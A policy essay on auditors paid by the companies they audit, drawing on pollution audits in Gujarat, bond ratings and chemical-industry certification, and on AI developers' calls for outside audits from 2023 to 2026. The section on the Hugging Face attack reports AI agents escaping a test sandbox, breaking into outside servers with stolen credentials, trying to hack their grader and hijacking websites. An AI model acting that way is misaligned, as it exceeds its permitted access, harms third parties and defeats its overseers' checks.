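Websites dropped vendors to reduce their legal risk, and they were more likely to keep the big ones. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. Johnson and colleagues found the same rise in concentration whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites' choices caused it rather than users'. A law can therefore favour large firms without costing small ones more to obey, if customers think a well-known supplier is safer. A small AI developer could lose customers to larger firms in the same way if those customers were held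 responsible for the models they used.

The result for the first week is the most reliable. Three-quarters of the fall in links happened within two days of the deadline, so a slow trend can't explain it. The later figures are harder to interpret because the industry was growing and there was no good comparison group of unaffected websites. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found a rise in concentration.

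Neither study shows that Zuckerberg supported the law for this reason, and it later cost his company money when France fined Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Users may have gained some privacy when websites cut their links to vendors, although most of the links returned within months. Johnson and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which advertising restrictions made the cigarette market more concentrated, which gives some support to the complaint by Philip Morris's competitors.

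### A seal of approval without the details

These companies wanted public trust, and what they did to win it sometimes benefited the public. The meat packers needed a guarantee that people would believe, which helped bring government inspectors into the slaughterhouses. Philip Morris needed respectability and backed a law that health groups also wanted, which gave those groups a powerful ally.

The disputes show where the companies' interests differed from the public's. The companies welcomed official approval but resisted information that would have helped people judge their products for themselves. The packers wanted a government stamp on their cans but opposed a date. Philip Morris wanted FDA oversight but opposed pictures of what smoking does to the body. Facebook wanted governments to set rules for elections, but it shut out researchers who were collecting its political advertisements.

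A firm can have good reasons to oppose a particular disclosure, such as a date that would make good food look stale. But a firm that wants an official endorsement will often gain less, or even lose, if the findings behind it are published. The limits an AI developer demands on what auditors may publish are therefore better evidence of its motives than its general support for audits.

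## Experiments and field studies on auditors paid by the audited

A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, and decides whether to rehire it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and neither firm survived the accounting scandal that broke in 2001. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted what else they could sell to their clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this, and companies continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

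In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) recount this history and test a reform of auditors' incentives. They say they knew of no earlier reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

### Polluting factories in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. Among other safeguards, the court barred audit firms from working for the same plant more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports. But the plants hired and paid the auditors, and regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports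 were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved a randomly chosen half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked each of these plants' auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the college staff. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors, and towards the end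 of the study the college staff rechecked a sample of those plants too.

The results for particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, show how auditors cheated under the old system. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

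The engineers did not find the cluster just under the limit that the auditors had reported, which shows that the auditors were inventing numbers. If plants had cleaned up exactly as much as the law demanded, or officials had set the limit at a level most plants already met, the engineers would have found the same cluster. Auditors had reason to invent a reading of 140 rather than 20, because 140 passes without attracting attention. Inventing a reading also cost less than taking a real measurement, which may be why auditors missed some very clean plants as well.

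Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But some cheating continued. Auditors reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. If the highest 1% of readings are capped, the fall is only 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

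The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest reports put them at risk of severe penalties, which the regulator seldom imposed on plants slightly over the limit. When its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

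The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There is some weaker evidence on the parts:

| Change | How it could help | Evidence that it worked by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | A plant can't look for a lenient auditor or sack a strict one | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | The auditor can afford to take readings, and earns the same whatever they show | None |
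| Rechecks by engineers | An invented reading may come to light | Tentative: audit firms became more accurate at ordinary plants after a recent recheck |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest work pays better | Moderate: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began |

The bonus can't explain the whole effect, because auditors under the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before the bonus began. The timing of the later jump suggests that the bonus contributed, but the researchers introduced it for every auditor in the new system at once, so something else that changed at the start of 2010 could have caused the jump.

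In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the new one. The new system therefore didn't simply attract more honest auditors. Higher earnings alone are also unlikely to explain the change, since the extra money would have helped the firms do better work at all plants.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the reform depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could profit from a reputation for leniency even with occasional rechecks. If nobody rechecked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee without doing the work, or pass some of it back to the plant. This reasoning is persuasive, but the sample was too small to test it.

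The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun colluding with the auditors they checked. Plants also knew the dates of their audits in advance, so they could have run their cleaning equipment harder on those days.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Bond ratings provide a cleaner test of how payment affects judgment, because one agency changed who paid it during the period studied while its main rival did not. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974, then switched to charging issuers too. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the ratings that both agencies gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

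While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated bonds higher than S&P did. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. A stronger economy can't explain this, since it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too. According to Jiang and colleagues, the rise cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year. S&P's ratings rose only where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect a higher fee or because the issuer's credit was weak.

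The higher ratings may have been more accurate, even though they look biased. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that issuers tell an agency more when they are its clients. If S&P had been too cautious about companies it knew little about, better information would have raised their ratings, which could explain the rise among weaker borrowers. This explains the link with fees less well, unless the higher fees also paid for more thorough work. The switch evidently changed the ratings, but it is unclear how much of the change was bias in issuers' favor.

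Charging the users of a rating doesn't guarantee honesty either. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so those who want a risky, high-yielding bond may also want it rated generously. In an unpublished draft, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. A bank that needed a certified AI model to satisfy its own regulator could similarly prefer a lenient certifier.

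### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

In the American chemical industry, companies began by assessing themselves and brought in outsiders later. Public opinion had turned against the industry in the 1980s, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It set out more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. Each company reported its own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

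King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted them by toxicity. They scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate for a typical plant of the same size and type.

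Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The difference in improvement was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where a firm's score commonly moved by about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left during the study. The results make it unlikely that the programme helped its members much, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm. Members may also have looked dirtier only because they measured their emissions more carefully.

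The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half, so members of Responsible Care could truthfully advertise great progress under the programme. But after 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have shifted public pressure onto companies outside it.

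King and Lenox also have an explanation for why Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, achieved so little. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch soon suffer if the agreement fails, because they live on the fish. The chemical companies were protecting their reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing pollution. King and Lenox thought such programmes might need "informed outsiders" who could find out what companies were doing and penalise them. They contrast Responsible Care with INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspector, which twice showed its findings to the federal regulator. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

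From 2005 the chemical association did require outside certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Neither result proves that the effect was zero, and accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

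What the certifiers examined may explain these results. In an early draft of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues describe the certificate as a check on management systems. A company had to show that it set environmental goals, measured its progress and had procedures for improving, but it didn't have to keep emissions below any particular level. In Gujarat, the auditors had to measure the pollution itself, and the regulator could shut a plant down. Those differences could plausibly explain why the auditors in Gujarat made a difference and the certifiers apparently did not, though the plants also differed in many other ways.

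### New York's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also post the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which compares each group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

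In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants, as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the students found an audit report for 18 (5%) and a notice for 13 (3%).

PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* took this to mean that only 18 employers had complied. The data can't show that, because an employer that doesn't use such software complies without posting anything. Others may use software but believe the law doesn't cover it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. An employer with an embarrassing audit could therefore decide that it had never needed one and post nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart. The students also found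 company websites slow and difficult to search, so they may have missed some reports.

Staying silent hurts an employer much less here than it hurts a seller in Grossman's model, because applicants can't tell whether the employer is hiding something or has no software to audit.

More audits appeared later, but Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public reports by early November 2024, sixteen months after the law took effect. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department mishandled complaints and got some of its own compliance reviews wrong. This finding makes it more likely that some of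 the silent employers were breaking the law, but doesn't show how many.

Even the audits that employers did post may not have told applicants much. The city's rules specify what data to use and what to report but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains, they let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same software in quite different ways.

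### How far the findings apply to AI developers

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest support for a specific design, in which someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor and pays enough for proper work, and someone else rechecks part of that work. The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI would choose and pay the auditors, but their work would still need rechecking. Ending the developer's payments to the auditor probably isn't enough if the developer still chooses the auditor, because an unpaid evaluator may hope to be picked to test the next model. A developer that asks for audits but insists on choosing the auditor wants to keep a central part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, although it might have a legitimate worry about its secrets.

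AI audits are easier to recheck than factory audits in one respect. A factory's smoke changes from hour to hour, but a developer can save an exact version of a model and let a second team run the same questions on it. A second auditor could also repeat simple counts, such as the number of users exempt from a safety filter.

A judgement about an AI model's danger is harder to recheck than a pollution reading. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, and the law set a limit on pollution. There is no agreed instrument for measuring how much a model would help someone build a biological weapon. If one team finds nothing alarming in four days and another finds a serious problem in twenty, the first team may have been honest but had less time.

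This makes an accuracy bonus risky. Evaluators who earned more for matching a second team's findings would do best to run the same tests as everyone else, which could discourage them from trying unusual ones. Paying extra for each serious fault that another team can reproduce might work better.

The small size of the AI industry is another obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test frontier models, and some specialise in one kind of risk. Choosing at random between two biology evaluators would offer little protection if both hoped to work with the same developer again. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes time to learn, which would suit AI companies because their systems are complicated. Regulators would also struggle to spot a suspicious cluster of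 results just under a threshold with only a few developers to compare, particularly if each one sets its own threshold.

An audit of whether a developer follows its own safety policy has the same weakness as the Responsible Care certificates. It can confirm that the company holds the meetings and writes the reports it promised, while the model remains as dangerous as before. Such audits are still worth having, because a company breaking its own rules is a worrying sign, but they need to be combined with tests of the models and safeguards. Bad reports also need to have consequences, since a developer that could ignore them might change very little. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up when honest reports reached a regulator willing to cut off their electricity.

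A law on AI audits could avoid New York City's problem by requiring every large developer to file either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it doesn't need one. The regulator could then investigate false statements and penalise companies that filed nothing. It is easier to determine whether a developer meets the revenue and computing thresholds in the California and New York laws than whether software influenced a hiring decision, but a regulator would still need access to the company's records to check how much computing power it had used.

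## When AI developers have asked for outside checks, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. In September 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a promise alongside Donald Trump to let outside auditors assess their safety controls. Between those dates, developers asked for outside checks in bursts. The table lists the main requests and pledges, and what happened in the two months before each.

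| Date | Who | What they asked for or promised | Binding on whom | Voluntary or legal | In the two months before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | OpenAI | Independent audits before new releases | Companies like OpenAI | Voluntary | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to the Senate | A licensing agency, safety standards and independent audits | Developers of the most capable models | Legal | An open letter called for a six-month pause; Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month |
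| 21 July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Internal and external testing before release | The signatories | Voluntary | The European Parliament backed a draft AI Act; the press reported a federal inquiry into OpenAI |
| 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, at a summit in Seoul | Published risk thresholds, and outside evaluations "as appropriate" | The signatories | Voluntary | Two leaders of an OpenAI safety team resigned; a safety bill advanced in California |
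| 8 September 2025 | Anthropic | Disclosure of safety procedures and incidents (SB 53) | Large developers | Legal | The White House called for less regulation |
| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI | A federal framework that includes third-party audits | Frontier developers | Legal | Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability caused alarm; Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Third-party tests, and a government power to block releases | Developers above set thresholds | Legal | The same events, then OpenAI's proposal |
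| 9 September 2026 | OpenAI | Mandatory national rules with independent assessments | A "handful" of well-resourced laboratories | Legal | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; audit bills passed in California |
| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | Itself at once, and others by law | Both | The same events; an Anthropic researcher resigned in public |
| 12 September 2026 | OpenAI | Evaluators with the same access | Itself | Voluntary | The same events, then Anthropic's pledge |
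| 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The signatories | Voluntary | More rogue agents came to light; California began investigating OpenAI |

### From licences to "red tape"

In his May 2023 testimony, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. He also wanted independent experts to check whether models met safety standards. OpenAI would have been one of the first companies bound by such a law. But he wasn't endorsing a particular bill, so he hadn't committed to any specific provisions.

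In the weeks before the hearing, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about good practice. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Respondents who worked for developers agreed with the 50 statements more, on average, than the others did. Altman was therefore asking for something that people in his own industry broadly supported. The survey is weak evidence about the companies, because employees' answers did not commit their employers and the researchers chose whom to invite.

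The promises that followed were weaker than Altman's proposal, and companies faced no legal penalty for breaking them. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that they would have both insiders and outsiders test their models before release. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, but they could decide for themselves when an outside evaluation was appropriate.

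By 2025 the American government had turned against regulation. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Altman had returned to the Senate that May and warned that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous for America's lead. Anthropic supported transparency laws but did not yet ask for mandatory testing. Amodei later explained that nobody had known exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. He also wrote that such modest measures "felt like all that was possible".

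OpenAI's enthusiasm for government checks seems to have depended a good deal on who was in government. Its requests became weaker when the government changed, although models were much more capable in 2025 than in 2023. If growing knowledge of the dangers had been the main reason for the requests, they should have become stronger. The change is partly defensible because the catastrophes people feared in 2023 hadn't happened by 2025.

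### Requests before the Hugging Face attack

By June 2026, both companies were again asking for binding rules. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework built on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The framework includes third-party audits, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute's reviewer complained that the blueprint lists duties without making clear that they form a sequence with "unstated prerequisites".

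Anthropic went further a few days later. Amodei compared frontier models to airliners, which must pass technical inspections before they carry passengers. He wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover a developer that used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

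These requests came before the Hugging Face attack, but developers were already under other pressure. Amodei cited the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, his company's model, as proof that the risks had arrived. In May the blogger Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described the Trump administration as "being dragged, kicking and screaming" towards supervising the release of new models. Zvi also noted, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, that a 269-page draft of a federal AI law appeared on the same day as OpenAI's blueprint. Companies that wanted to shape the coming rules therefore had good reason to speak up that month.

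According to Zvi's *AI #173*, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Friday evening in June, days after Anthropic had published its proposal. Officials said that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amodei tried to explain why he saw no need for a shutdown, but it went ahead. He still kept asking Congress to create a power to block unsafe models, and included it in the legislative outline he published in November. His continued support after the shutdown is fairly good evidence that he was sincere. It is not conclusive, because his version of the power would require an outside assessment first and include protections against political favouritism, which would have made the June shutdown much harder.

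OpenAI commented once more before the attack became public. On 15 July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the state laws as steps towards a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The attack had ended two days earlier, but OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

### The Hugging Face attack and September 2026

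OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general says the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. They also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,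 alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Reuters then reported that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised messages, and that other agents had hijacked a German website in the spring. OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing, the fourth such case.

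On the same day, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, and asked Congress to act before it adjourned in December. He also wanted developers to promptly notify victims in writing if a model broke into another organisation's systems. That duty could have applied to OpenAI in its own recent cases. The proposal is consistent with a company that had learned from those cases, but also with one trying to repair its reputation.

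Lehane also endorsed four Californian bills, two of which concerned outside assessors and auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had declined to endorse some of the four before, and said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the company had lobbied against some of them. The legislature had already passed all four when Lehane endorsed them, and the governor signed the two on assessors and auditors the same day. An endorsement that late couldn't have helped the bills much, though it did put the company on record as supporting them.

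Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* three days later. He wanted to slow down partly because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. His embedded evaluators would watch how a company trains its models as well as test the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*.

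He also said he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous model might behave. He thought developers would therefore have had little use for the extra time. This is a good argument about when to slow down, but a weaker reason to delay bringing in outside evaluators, who need practice and could have been learning how a developer works while the stakes were lower.

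Altman replied within hours. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the essay prompted the timing of his pledge but wasn't the only reason for it. Once Anthropic had promised access, a refusal from OpenAI would have been conspicuous, especially after the events of that summer.

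The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of its text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". A committee of the company's board receives the reports. The signatories also agree to meet to write common standards and accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

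The Accord isn't legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor and sets no test method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The chemical industry's certificates had the same weakness. The passages that the Western Journal quotes don't mention publishing the auditor's findings. The Accord still promises more than the companies did in 2023, when outsiders were only to test the models, but a developer could keep the promise without telling the public what the auditor found.

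### Pressure from staff, regulators and a court

The companies were also under pressure from their own employees. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is the problem in the race game. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI cofounders who had since left the company, added supporting comments. Shengjia Zhao agreed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

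The employees did not ask for audits, but their statement evidently influenced how Amodei presented the idea. He used their phrase as the title of his plan and called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The statement is a worse measure of staff opinion than the 2023 survey in that a petition counts only the people who agree, but a better one in that these employees put their names to a request that could slow their own employers down.

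Several safety researchers also resigned from Anthropic and OpenAI, which added to the pressure on both companies, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026). One of them, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a widely shared post. His resignation can't have started discussions that Altman said had been going on for weeks, but it could have affected how soon the companies spoke publicly.

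It's harder to know how much the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) influenced the companies. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, and Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The inquiry could have influenced everything the companies did from July onwards if they knew about it from the start. But if they learned of it when the public did, it can't explain any of those actions, even the Accord, which came a day earlier.

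California sued OpenAI on 16 November, so the lawsuit can't have prompted the September pledges. Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened his investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, which might have made the Accord more attractive to the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI named four outside evaluators in the week of the lawsuit. OpenAI had promised evaluators two months earlier, so the suit may have affected when it announced them but probably not its decision to use them.

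The suit also alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has tested this, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the allegation is true, OpenAI gave very little to a state investigator while inviting in evaluators it had chosen itself. A company facing a lawsuit has ordinary legal reasons to be guarded, but an investigator with the power to punish is the kind of outsider that made a difference in Gujarat.

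### The companies that said less

Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly all the specific requests. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counted four leading laboratories that endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, but an endorsement could be very brief. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". (Anthropic is also a major customer for his data centres.)

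Google and Meta have joined every large collective promise in the table (the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Accord) but made none of the individual ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, welcomed the Accord as a "significant positive step". Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, joined a second round of the White House commitments in September 2023 and then signed the Accord. Some of the 2023 signatories didn't sign the Accord. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting, but neither signed the document.

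The heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company reportedly helped stop a proposed self-regulatory body in August. Within seven weeks, they signed an Accord that lets each company work with its own auditor. This suggests they objected more to giving a shared body power over them than to outside auditors. They may have been right that such a body would entrench the leading companies.

The US government had been bringing these companies together for some time. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy with the result. A government invitation seems to have influenced the quieter companies more than the attack did, because they made their commitment at a White House event and not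 in the weeks after 21 July.

### Learning, forestalling, or waiting for an audience

Most of the requests in the table came within two months after an incident or a step towards a law, but this could often happen by chance. If such events happened at random, once every two months on average, a date picked at random would have a 63% chance of falling within two months after one. With one event a month, the chance would be 86%. Events came even faster in the summer of 2026, so almost any request made that September would have followed one. Anyone who compiles such a table also already knows the dates of the requests, and can usually find an event shortly before each.

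The rows aren't independent either. The September pledges were responses to many of the same events, and Altman made his in response to Amodei's. It would be more accurate to count September 2026 as one episode than as four confirmations of a pattern.

Even if the pattern is real, the dates alone aren't enough to identify the motive behind it. A company might ask for checks after an accident because it learned from the accident. It might also expect a strict law and hope to get a milder one, as Philip Morris did. Or it might have wanted checks all along and waited until politicians would listen. Lehane's talk of a "policy window" and Amodei's account of 2025 both fit this third explanation.

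The content of the requests gives some evidence of the developers' motives. A wish to forestall stricter rules explains the Accord well, because a voluntary promise made at the White House lets the government say that it has acted. It explains Amodei's requests less well, since he kept asking for a law that could block his own models. But his motives became harder to read after the November elections. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and two members of Congress are proposing to ban superintelligence permanently. Mandatory audits are milder than a ban, so asking for them could also be a way to avoid one. Public opinion makes a ban somewhat more plausible. In a September poll cited in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*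 (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

A proper test of whether incidents lead developers to ask for outside checks would need a comparison with similar companies that had no incident, or with similar incidents that no request followed. Some incidents were not followed by a request. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI did not respond by asking for mandatory audits. Developers that said less, such as Google, are a rough comparison group of companies without an incident. Google heard the same news as OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, but those two, whose agents had broken into other people's systems, offered the most. This makes it more likely that the incidents mattered, but it doesn't show why, because the two companies had both the most to learn from the incidents and the most to fear from lawmakers.

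None of the developers in the table asked for a binding outside check during a quiet period, but two requests came with relatively little pressure. OpenAI published its statement of February 2023 before the calls for a pause and Altman's invitation to the Senate, and the Bing episode that month was more embarrassing than dangerous. But the statement was not binding, and two years later Altman opposed making government approval a condition of release. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in September 2025, when the federal government was hostile to regulation and no recent accident had created pressure to act. That took some independence, although the bill was already before the legislature and Anthropic was backing disclosure, not outside testing.

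## How developers lobbied on bills that would require audits

In March 2024, Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* argued that the AI sector needed effective outside testing of frontier systems. Such a statement places no burden on a company until a legislature sets the details, and California's legislature was already trying to decide who would do the testing, how often, and what would happen afterwards.

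### California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, was aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to adopt a safety plan and, from January 2026, hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied with the law. Earlier amendments would have started the audits only in 2028, according to a California Assembly analysis.

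On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told an Assembly committee that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted to let companies decide what went into their safety plans, drop the proposed state agency that would have set standards, and give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. Under its proposal, the state could have acted before any harm occurred only if a company had no safety plan, failed to follow its plan or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe.

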